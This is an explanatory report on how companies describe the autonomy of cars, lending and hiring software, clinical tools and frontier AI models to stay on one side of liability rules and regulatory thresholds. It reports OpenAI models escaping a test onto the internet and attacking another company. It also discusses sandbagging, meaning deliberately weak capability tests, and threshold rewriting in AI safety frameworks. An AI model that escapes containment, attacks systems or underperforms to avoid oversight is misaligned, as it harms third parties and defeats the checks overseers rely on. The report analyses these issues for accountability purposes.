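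To qualify for authorisation, a car must be able to travel safely and legally without anyone watching it or the road, ready to intervene immediately. A company therefore can't get authorisation for a car that needs a vigilant driver. But if its car doesn't need one, the company can still choose not to apply and leave the driver responsible. In 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027, so nobody yet knows how many companies will apply.

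In Germany in 2022, Mercedes-Benz began selling Drive Pilot, a Level 3 feature that drove the car in slow motorway traffic while the driver did something else. Mercedes said it would accept responsibility for crashes the system caused, provided the driver took over when asked. In January 2026 the newspaper Handelsblatt reported that Mercedes was leaving Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class because demand was low and the system was expensive to produce. The company concentrated instead on a Level 2 system that also works in cities and leaves the driver responsible.

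Factors other than liability could also explain the end of Drive Pilot. A system that lets the driver look away needs extra sensors and backup equipment, and Drive Pilot worked only on certain roads and at limited speeds. But Mercedes found it more attractive to sell a more capable feature that claimed a lower level of autonomy. A buyer comparing the two levels might easily have mistaken the change for a step backwards.

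The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products, including software, that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and it doesn't use driving levels. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider how the maker presented it. An advertisement that exaggerates autonomy can therefore raise the standard of safety. Understating autonomy can lower the standard only to a degree because, according to the directive's preamble, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

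The directive also makes it harder for a maker to blame a supervisor when the victim is someone else, because the maker's liability to the victim stays the same even if a third party contributed to the harm. If a court applied that rule to the *Benavides* figures and found the car defective, Tesla would owe the victims all $129 million in compensation and would have to pursue McGee for his share. European courts would probably award far less for the same injuries, and the directive provides no punitive damages. A driver who is hurt and at fault can still lose some or all of their compensation. The directive wouldn't have helped Moffatt, because it doesn't cover purely financial losses.

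### Would strict liability make claims honest?

Under strict liability, a developer pays for harm whether or not it was careless. If it had to pay the full cost regardless of what the user or the machine did, it would gain nothing by blaming either. That should make its claims about autonomy honest, but only if the rule covers every system and not just those the developer calls autonomous.

In this invented example, buyers pay $300 more for a car if its developer calls it self-driving. System A needs supervision and causes $200 of harm per car if the developer says so, but $700 if the developer calls the car self-driving and drivers stop watching. System B needs no supervision and causes $400 of harm per car under either description. The table shows the extra revenue minus what the developer pays for harm.

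| Who pays for harm | A, called supervised | A, called self-driving | B, called supervised | B, called self-driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer always pays 10% | −$20 | $230 | −$40 | $260 |
| Developer always pays everything | −$200 | −$400 | −$400 | −$100 |
| Developer pays everything if it claims self-driving, otherwise 10% | −$20 | −$400 | −$40 | −$100 |

The developer does best by overstating A's autonomy when it always pays 10%, and by describing both systems accurately when it always pays everything. But when full liability depends on the claim, it does best by calling both systems supervised, which is false for B. The British approach carries this risk, at least for a company that can sell the same car under either description.

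Full liability discourages overstatement in this example only because the false claim causes another $500 of harm. If drivers watched the road just as carefully whatever the developer called system A, it would pay $200 either way and earn $300 more by overstating. Strict liability for injuries would also have done little in Nate's case, where investors lost money but no one was hurt.

Business groups object that heavy liability would keep useful products off the market. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which the Chamber filed with three other trade groups to support Tesla's appeal, argues that makers will abandon safety features if juries punish them for what reckless drivers do. In the example, a developer that always pays everything loses $200 on each car with system A, so it might drop the feature even if the feature prevents more crashes than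 it causes. Part of the answer is that drivers and victims already pay for these crashes. A developer that took over the cost could charge more for the car, while drivers paid less for insurance. That answer doesn't cover punitive damages, which come on top of the harm and are hard to predict.

Some developers have tried to change the liability rules instead. A Florida bill to limit the liability of makers of advanced driving systems died in committee in March 2026, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026).

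Developers would have less reason to label every system supervised if courts checked whether the supervision was real. A court could ask how often users had ignored the system's warnings, whether the developer knew, and whether a person had enough time and information to step in. Tesla's log of McGee's 23 strikeouts was that kind of evidence. For an AI agent, the equivalent would be a record of how long people took to approve its actions and how often they refused.

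## Rules that apply only above a threshold of autonomy

Courts usually examine human supervision after something has gone wrong. Many regulators who want to act earlier use a regulatory threshold, a degree of autonomy above which extra legal duties apply. California's reporting requirement for autonomous cars and the Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons both use one. A threshold spares simple tools the burdens meant for riskier ones, but it also gives the developer of a system just above it a reason to describe the system as just below. Developers often justify that description by adding a person whose review changes very little.

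### What a nominal reviewer saves

Suppose a lender's software assesses 10,000 loan applications a month, and the law imposes duties that cost €300,000 a year if no person takes part in the decisions. Reviewers cost €40 an hour. If they spend five minutes on each application, the lender pays them €400,000 a year, which is more than the duties would cost. If they click "approve" after six seconds, the lender pays them €8,000 a year. If the regulator counts both arrangements as human decisions, the lender can use the six-second reviews to avoid the duties and save €292,000 a year.

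A developer whose system is well below the threshold gains nothing from such a reviewer, and one whose system is far above it would need a less believable story to appear below it. Developers can therefore be expected to describe many systems as just below the threshold. That alone wouldn't prove dishonesty, because some companies will have redesigned their products so that people decide more, which may be what the legislators wanted. An investigator has to find out whether people actually decide more or the developer only changed the description.

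Four laws draw the line in different places:

| Law | What brings a system above the line | A cheap way to stay below it |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A significant decision based "solely" on automated processing | Have a person sign off on each decision |
| EU AI Act, Article 6(3) | Use in a listed sensitive area, unless the system poses no significant risk | Describe the system as doing preparatory work |
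| New York City's Local Law 144 | The tool's output outweighs every other factor, overrules them or is the only one | State that another factor counts just as much |
| US rules on clinical decision support | A clinician can't independently review the basis for a recommendation, among other tests | Display reasons that nobody has time to read |

### "Solely" automated decisions in Europe

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that another law authorises. If a company relies on consent or a contract, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

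Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* explains that lawyers had long worried about the word "solely". Read literally, it would let a company avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. European data protection authorities rejected that reading in guidelines they adopted in 2018. They wanted the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision.

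In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided a case against Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic and treated the deactivations as automated decisions under Article 22. The ruling doesn't show that Uber had set up the review to avoid that article.

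Companies can also split the work, so that one firm's software produces a score and another firm's employee makes the decision. When a person identified as OQ, who had been refused a loan, asked the German credit agency SCHUFA how it had calculated a credit score, SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and the banks decided. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, disagreed in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). As Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* reports, it held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so the article protects people even if they have never invoked it.

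The ruling rested on the German court's finding that a low score led to a refusal "in almost all cases", and Verfassungsblog (2023), a website on constitutional law, stresses how much depended on this. The ruling also reflected concern about a gap in protection. A person subject to an automated decision is entitled to meaningful information about its logic, but under SCHUFA's reading the agency that knew the logic would not have had to explain it to anyone.

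After SCHUFA, the presence of a human decision-maker matters less than how that person uses the score. But the judgment also created a new threshold, and lenders don't know exactly when they begin to draw "strongly" on a score. A bank that departs from the score in one case in a thousand presumably does, while a bank that departs from it in one case in five has a better argument that it doesn't.

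In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of cases in which companies may make solely automated decisions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected to replacing a prohibition that had limited exceptions. The change would have weakened protection, but also left companies with less to gain from a sham reviewer. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reported that a later draft from the member states no longer contained the change. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026) reported that the wider package was still moving through the Council and Parliament in mid-July 2026, with decisions due after the summer.

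### The AI Act's exemption for minor roles

The EU's AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, including those that companies use in listed areas such as hiring and credit. Article 6(3) exempts a system in one of these areas if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". To qualify, the system must do at least one of four things:

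- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished
- detect patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing a person's earlier assessment unless someone properly reviews it
- prepare for an assessment that someone else will make.

A system that profiles individuals can't use the exemption, so a vendor couldn't claim it by calling software that ranks applicants on their personal traits "preparatory". Software that summarises job interviews without scoring anyone is harder to classify, because its role depends on how recruiters use it. The summary is preparation if they read the whole transcript, but if they read only the summary, what it leaves out could determine who gets the job.

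The provider makes this assessment itself, before the product goes on sale. It must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The Commission's proposal to amend the Act would have dropped the registration duty, but Parliament and the Council refused, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. They were right to keep it, because registration creates a record of each provider that claims the exemption, even though the provider escapes the other duties. Authorities can also fine a provider if they find that it misclassified a system to circumvent the rules.

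There can't yet be evidence that providers are avoiding these duties, because the duties haven't started. The same amendments postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems (European Parliament, 2026). Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* notes that the Commission has also published draft guidelines on classification. Providers may therefore still learn that a description they planned to use won't work.

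### New York's missing hiring audits

There is much more data on Local Law 144, which New York City began enforcing in July 2023. It covers automated tools that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's judgment in hiring or promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must notify candidates, commission a yearly independent audit for racial and sex bias, and publish a summary of the results.

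The city's rules define "substantially assist or replace" narrowly. A tool is covered only if the employer relies solely on its score, ranking or other simplified output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's judgment. Two employers could use the same software, and the law might cover only one of them. An employer that gives the software's score 40% of the weight and an interview 30% is covered, but it would not be if it gave each 35%. Nobody outside the company can see the weights, and a recruiter might not follow them.

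In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested compliance by having 155 students search employers' websites as if they were looking for work. Each student had up to 30 minutes per employer. The students covered 391 employers, 267 of which were advertising jobs in New York City.

| Employers | Number | Published a bias audit | Posted a notice to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
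| Not advertising jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger search, which ran until November 2024 and found 116 audits. The search found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report had found that more than 98% of those companies used applicant-tracking software.

#### What the low counts can prove

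Nobody knows how many employers use a tool the law covers, so these figures don't establish that most are evading it. Applicant-tracking software, for example, may only store CVs, in which case the law doesn't cover it. The 14 published audits would mean 50% compliance if 28 of the 267 employers advertising in New York used a covered tool, but 7% if 200 did. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the law required one.

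They list seven possible reasons for a missing audit. The employer may not use such a tool, may never have heard of the law, may have decided that the law doesn't apply, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have done an audit and chosen not to publish it. It may also have complied in ways the students couldn't see, by sending notices privately or posting the documents somewhere obscure. Only some of these are violations, and fewer still involve a false account of what the tool does.

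Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them, which points to the threshold but doesn't settle the question. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found other employers avoiding the tools too. These employers had changed their practices, so the lack of an audit would accurately reflect what they were doing.

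Other employers seemed confused about the law or were hedging. Some told applicants that they did not rely "solely" on automated tools, but that alone doesn't exempt them, because the law also covers a tool that outweighs everything else. Another published an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool wasn't covered.

The most direct evidence of deliberate non-compliance came from interviews with auditors for a companion study. Several said that clients had paid for audits of covered tools and then declined to publish them. These employers may have feared discrimination lawsuits, which could cost far more than the city's maximum fine of $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. They weren't necessarily pretending that people made the decisions. US regulators often treat it as a warning sign if one group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Only 9 of the 386 ratios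 in the audits that Wright and colleagues found were below that mark, yet auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail the test. Employers with bad results appear less likely to publish them.

#### The comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law ineffective. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

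The 32 companies behind the comptroller's figure had all published audits, as Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, so they had already accepted that the law might apply. The potential violations concerned matters such as the auditor's independence and the quality of the data. Because the sample excluded employers that had published nothing, the figure doesn't measure how many employers avoid the law.

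The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But it relied mainly on complaints, and 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Rejected applicants also rarely know how much weight a score had. The department agreed to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools, which could reveal what recruiters do with a score. It declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a way to find violators nobody had complained about.

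Enforcement may be getting stricter. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department has more money and staff and a commissioner known for aggressive enforcement. It advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

### Medical advice that a doctor can check

In the United States, software that advises clinicians can escape regulation as a medical device if a clinician remains in charge. Congress set four conditions in 2016. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's records. It must support or give recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition. Finally, the professional must be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, and the developer must not intend anyone to rely primarily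 on the software.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interpreted these conditions strictly in its 2022 guidance. Software that gave a clinician one specific recommendation generally counted as a device, while software that offered a list of options could be exempt. A developer could therefore avoid having its software classed as a device by adding alternatives to the recommendation, even if only one option made medical sense.

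The FDA's revised guidance of January 2026 reduced that incentive. The agency said it did not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions. A developer no longer has to make its software less clear to keep it unregulated. But more software can now give doctors a single recommendation without FDA review, so patients depend more on their doctors' ability to check the advice.

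A developer can show the evidence behind every recommendation and state that doctors are expected to read it, but a doctor with ten minutes per patient may accept the recommendation without doing so. The software could remain exempt even if few doctors looked at the evidence, because the test concerns what the developer intends and what the clinician is able to review. The FDA has recognised part of the problem by treating urgent decisions differently, since a clinician may have no time to check.

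Counting the developers who exploit this would be very difficult, because exempt software doesn't have to be registered with the FDA. As in New York, a product could be missing from the record because it really is advisory or because its developer understated its autonomy.

### Thresholds that AI companies set for themselves

The companies building the most advanced AI models also use thresholds, which they write themselves. Their public safety frameworks name dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each would trigger. Several thresholds concern AI research, because a model that could improve AI with little human help might advance faster than people could check it.

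| Company | Threshold, in outline | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fully automates, or dramatically speeds up, the work of large, top-tier research teams | Pursuing related goals in a public safety roadmap |
| OpenAI, High | As useful as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Stronger security controls |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for months | Safeguards during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release the model |
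| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Has helped AI progress run substantially faster than it did historically | Tighter security and a review of the safety case |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Could fully automate any Google team working to improve AI, at similar cost | Tighter security and a review of the safety case |

The Anthropic row is based on version 3.0 of the company's policy, from February 2026. The most recent version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect in July. OpenAI's thresholds come from its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, and Google DeepMind's from the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. Each company decides whether its own model has crossed the threshold. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the company's leaders. Anthropic's policy provides for outsiders to review its risk reports, but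 the company still makes the decision.

Only some of these thresholds measure autonomy. A threshold worded as "fully automate" does, but one worded as "speed up" could be met by a tool that researchers direct at every step. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, tracked "model autonomy" as a separate category. The 2025 version tracks AI self-improvement. It treats long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, as a research area with no threshold.

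The consequences of crossing a threshold have also changed. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model that passed a threshold could be deployed only with the safeguards assigned to that threshold. Under version 3.0, crossing the automated-research threshold commits the company to pursue goals in its roadmap, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Because crossing the threshold now has few consequences, Anthropic has less reason to deny that a model has crossed it, but an honest admission also gives people outside the company less protection.

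A company can also change its own thresholds. Anthropic revised its policy in April (twice), May and July 2026, and the May revision changed the threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Some changes are sensible corrections. When introducing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said that models had approached its thresholds and that there was real doubt about whether they had passed them. But a developer that rewrites an ambiguous threshold just as its models approach it will find it hard to prove that it wasn't trying to avoid the requirements that apply above it.

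#### Sixteen researchers and one threshold

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report released with the model in February 2026, shows how such a decision can depend mainly on opinion. The threshold at the time was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. The model did so well on most of the automated tests that the tests could no longer rule out this ability. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. It reported that none of them believed the model could become a drop-in replacement for such a researcher within three months, even with better tools.

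That unanimity came after a second round of questions. Five of the 16 had at first answered that such a replacement was likely within three months or already possible. Anthropic had reason to follow up, since several of the five had also given answers that were hard to reconcile with this, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. It contacted all five and reported that each had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or was more pessimistic on reflection.

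This method is weak because Anthropic rechecked only the answers that would have put the model over the threshold. Some of the other 11 respondents may also have misread the question, or might have changed their minds if a colleague had asked them to reconsider. Interviewing all 16, or having someone outside the company conduct the interviews, would have been fairer. The respondents also worked for the company whose product they were judging, and could guess the consequences of answering yes.

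Survey respondents also estimated that the model had raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. But a tool can double someone's productivity and still be unable to do the job alone. Self-reported gains are also unreliable. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster when they had actually taken 19% longer.

Anthropic did not present the result as certain, and expected such judgments to become more ambiguous. It also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, which its policy would have required had the model crossed the threshold. When it is unclear whether a model has crossed the threshold, acting as though it has is a good response, because the safeguard then doesn't depend on 16 people's opinions.

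#### OpenAI and long-range autonomy

OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, on the same day. It was the first model the company treated as High risk for cybersecurity. According to the Midas Project, a watchdog group, OpenAI's framework then required safeguards to prevent the model from acting against OpenAI's wishes inside the company, but OpenAI released the model without them. The group alleged that this broke SB 53, a California law that requires large AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish.

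OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only when High cyber capability was combined with long-range autonomy. It said that neither proxy tests nor its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had found such autonomy in the model. Critics answered that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release. The ambiguity predated the dispute, since *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside summary of the 2025 document, had listed these safeguards with the word "probably".

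In its launch announcement, OpenAI told customers that GPT-5.3-Codex could take on long-running tasks and called it "our first model that was instrumental in creating itself", because engineers had used early versions to debug its training and manage its deployment. But OpenAI reported in the system card that the model had not reached the High threshold for AI self-improvement. These statements can all be true. A model could work for hours on some tasks without being reliable enough to count as autonomous over long periods, and could help build itself without matching a mid-career engineer. However, "long-running" has no agreed length, and OpenAI had no definitive test of long-range autonomy, so an outsider couldn't tell how much the two accounts differed.

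Other companies also have reason to advertise how much of their own research AI does while concluding that it does too little to cross a threshold. In a study of its workforce published in December 2025, Anthropic reported that 132 engineers and researchers used Claude in about 60% of their work, on average. Most of them said they could fully delegate no more than 20% of their work. The share that people can fully delegate is a better measure of autonomy than the 60% figure, which is more useful for advertising.

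Self-improvement has also received less outside scrutiny than other risks. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an online essay, points out that outside bodies tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks, but that its system card lists no outside tests for self-improvement. The essay also criticises OpenAI for never defining which safeguards would be adequate at the Critical level. Both criticisms are fair, but the commercial motive the essay emphasises doesn't prove that OpenAI has misjudged any particular model.

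### Deliberately weak tests

A developer can keep its model's measured autonomy below a threshold by deliberately running too few tests or using weak elicitation, which is called developer sandbagging. Elicitation means getting a model to perform at its best by giving it suitable tools, clear instructions, enough time and several attempts. "Sandbagging" more often describes a model that underperforms on purpose, but here the people running the test are responsible.

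Small choices about how to test a model can put it above or below a threshold. Suppose a company considers a model below the threshold if it solves less than 20% of a set of research problems, and the model has an 8% chance of solving each problem on any one attempt. With one attempt per problem, it scores about 8%. With ten independent attempts, it solves about 57% of the problems at least once. Ten attempts is the better test if a user could easily recognise the successful one, and one attempt is better if a failure would have serious consequences. Because a developer could defend either choice, a dishonest one is hard to prove.

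No publicly documented case shows a frontier AI developer deliberately weakening its tests to stay below an autonomy threshold. Weak testing is easier to find, but a deadline or a limited budget can explain it. The Remote Labor Index's testers, for example, used a simpler set-up before July 2026 but were not trying to hide anything. Cheating of this kind has been proven in the car industry, where Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that could recognise an emissions test and reduce pollution during the test.

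Developers sometimes report that a model is near or above a threshold, which a simple account of their incentives would not predict. In July 2026, after OpenAI models had escaped from a test onto the internet and attacked another company, critics quoted in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) asked why this did not count as Critical cyber capability. OpenAI was treating its newest model, GPT-5.6, as High. OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in a later model, and announced this one day after reaching that conclusion. The announcement is evidence that developers don't always choose the lower label, although this threshold concerns hacking, which a company may find harder to stay quiet about after a public incident.

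One useful check is to compare how a company tests the same model for different readers. If its launch announcement reports scores from ten attempts with specially built tools, but its safety tests allow only one attempt with basic tools, the company knew how to get better performance from the model and should have to explain why it didn't do so in the safety tests.

### Better lines

Legislators could replace the jump at the threshold with duties that grow in proportion to automation. In the lending example, the annual cost of €300,000 could become €2.50 for each of the 120,000 applications that no person had properly considered. A lender that misdescribed 1% of its decisions would then save €3,000. Under the old rule, a small misdescription near the line could save the whole €300,000. However, a lender that claimed to review everything while reviewing nothing would save as much as before.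 Graduated duties are therefore most useful against small exaggerations, but they make the law more complicated.

Some laws and proposals depend on whether human involvement in a decision is meaningful. A bill introduced in New York in January 2026, BillTrack50's *NY A09601* (2026), would ban automated employment decisions without "meaningful human review". Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved. Regulators would have to define "meaningful", and the obvious measure, how often reviewers overrule the software, is ambiguous. Reviewers who overrule it in 0.2% of cases may be approving its decisions without checking them, or the software may rarely make mistakes.

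A regulator could resolve that by planting errors, for example by mixing 100 fictitious loan applications into the queue, each with an obviously wrong recommendation. Catching 85 of them would show that a reviewer is exercising judgment and catching only 4 would show the opposite, however often the reviewer disagrees with the system overall. The test costs little, harms no real applicant and is hard to pass by clicking through applications without reading them. It works less well where nobody knows the right answer, as in many hiring decisions. Reviewers might also pay more attention while they expected a test, so the regulator would need to keep planting cases.

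Thresholds could depend on outcomes, so that duties apply to anyone who refuses loans or rejects job applicants on a large scale, whether a person or a machine decides. Adding a human reviewer would then not exempt anyone. But the rule would also burden employers who read every application themselves, including those that legislators wanted to spare. For frontier AI, Google DeepMind's acceleration threshold and part of OpenAI's Critical threshold depend on research having already sped up. Such a speedup is harder to dispute than the results of a staff survey, but waiting for it may leave too little time to prepare safeguards.

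Wherever legislators set the threshold, they can require any company that considers itself below it to declare this and give its reasons, as the AI Act does for its exemption. If New York had had such a rule, the 23 employers that told researchers the law didn't apply to them would have had to give the city their reasons. Investigators could then have asked to watch a recruiter use the software.

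## How autonomy can be measured

Investigators need to measure autonomy to check a company's claim that its system stays below a threshold. They can test which tasks the system finishes without help, study logs of real use, count how often people intervene, or read the code. Each method measures something slightly different, so a developer that has used several can publish whichever result suits its audience.

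### Time horizons

The evaluator METR gives AI agents tasks that people have also attempted, and nobody helps the agents while they work. It summarises the results as a time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as how long a human expert takes on tasks that an agent is expected to complete half the time.

The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, used 170 tasks. METR (2026) later expanded the set to 228, of which 31 take a person at least eight hours. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. For some tasks, it has only an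 expert's estimate of the time. Each agent attempts each task several times, and METR marks every attempt as a pass or a fail.

METR then fits a logistic curve to the results. If *t* is the time a task takes a person and *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, the curve can be written as:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)ᵝ)

The number *β* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When the task length *t* equals the horizon *h*, the chance of success is one half whatever *β* is. An agent with a 12-hour horizon and a *β* of 1 should succeed 80% of the time on three-hour tasks, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about seven minutes. The seven-minute figure is an extrapolation, and METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more short tasks. Still, a buyer who needs 99% reliability can't assume that an agent with a 12-hour horizon can be left alone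 with a day's work.

The 50% figure describes tasks near the horizon as a group, and success rates on individual tasks vary widely. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The time horizons of the latest agents are hard to estimate because the test tasks have become too easy for them. In early 2026 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the interval is so wide because the model could already do most of the test. Cotra adds that the times humans need for the longest tasks are more often guesses. In May METR added an early version of Claude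 Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR published a new version of its time horizon measurements in November 2026, with tasks that would take people far longer and some that are more open-ended. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that one new task was to design a test of AI models that METR's staff would find useful, and that none of the AI-designed tests were useful enough. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model with a long time horizon on work that a computer can score therefore may not have an equally long one on work that needs judgment.

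METR warns that its tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, and that the people who set the human times had no more background than a new hire, so an employee who knows the codebase may finish the same work much faster. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic checks.

### The hardest task an agent can do reliably

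Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, object to using human time at all, because it mixes the difficulty of a task with the ability of the people who happened to do it. They measure complexity in steps instead. Their software takes a record of an agent's work and groups its clicks and keystrokes into meaningful steps, such as changing the layout of a slide. A task's complexity is its number of steps, *k*. If *SR*(*k*) is the agent's success rate on tasks with *k* steps, and *H* is the success rate the user requires, then:

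autonomy = the largest *k* for which *SR*(*k*) ≥ *H*

This is close to what a manager wants to know before delegating work, and it makes the required reliability explicit. The answer depends heavily on that requirement, as these invented results show:

| Steps in the task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 97% | 93% | 86% | 81% | 62% | 83% |

A user who requires 90% reliability would rate this agent at two steps, while one who requires 80% would rate it at six, even though it fails more than a third of five-step tasks. Perhaps the test included only a few six-step tasks and they were easy. Wang and colleagues ask for statistical confidence at the chosen level, which would rule out some flukes, but a careful buyer would also check that the agent passes at every lower level.

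Steps are an imperfect measure of difficulty too. When Wang and colleagues had a language model compare tasks at neighbouring levels, it rated the one with more steps as more complex in 82.6% of cases. They acknowledge that a step count mostly ignores uncertainty and how much the parts of a task depend on each other. Filling in a ten-field form may take more steps than deciding whether to recall a product. The count is also based on the steps an agent took, so a roundabout route could make an easy task look complex.

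### What usage logs record

A test measures what an agent can do alone, but customers may let it do less. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) looked at real use, including sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic measured the length of each turn, which starts when Claude begins working and ends when Claude finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts.

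The median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds. The widely reported figure was the 99.9th percentile, the length exceeded by about one turn in a thousand. It grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, while nearly every percentile below the 99th hardly changed. A headline that Claude Code was "working autonomously for twice as long" would therefore describe only its longest turns.

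Anthropic found that the longest turns grew smoothly, without jumps when it released new models. It inferred that better models were only part of the cause, and that users were also learning to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious work. But turn length can understate or overstate autonomy. In Fast Mode, Opus 4.6 produces output 2.5 times as quickly. If turn length depended only on output speed, a 45-minute turn would shrink to 18 minutes with no loss of autonomy. A turn can also be long because the agent is stuck, as Devin was when it spent more than a day trying to do something that its hosting service didn't support.

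Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Claude's success rate on the most challenging tasks doubled over the same period, which makes it less likely that interventions fell because people had become careless or were setting easier tasks. This evidence is limited because Claude itself judged which tasks were hard and which had succeeded, and because the intervention figure covers all sessions while the success rate covers only the hardest tasks.

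#### Approvals and interruptions

The logs also show that measured autonomy depends on which interventions a developer counts. New users let Claude Code run without approving its actions in roughly 20% of sessions, while users who had completed about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. A developer that counted only interruptions would conclude that experienced users gave the agent less autonomy.

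Experienced users probably gave Claude more autonomy than new users did. Suppose Claude takes ten actions in a turn. A new user who approves each one intervenes ten times, not counting interruptions. An experienced user who lets Claude act without approval but interrupts 9% of turns intervenes 0.09 times per turn on average. Anthropic takes the interruptions as a sign that experienced users are still watching. That is plausible, but nobody can tell from a log how closely they watched the other 91% of turns.

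Anthropic sees much less of what happens when customers build their own agents on its models. It can examine individual actions but can't reliably link them into sessions. In a sample of nearly a million such actions, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. Claude classified the actions and often marked human involvement where there was none. But a customer's staff could also have reviewed some of the seemingly unsupervised actions later, outside Anthropic's view.

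#### Why 5 hours and 42 minutes are not comparable

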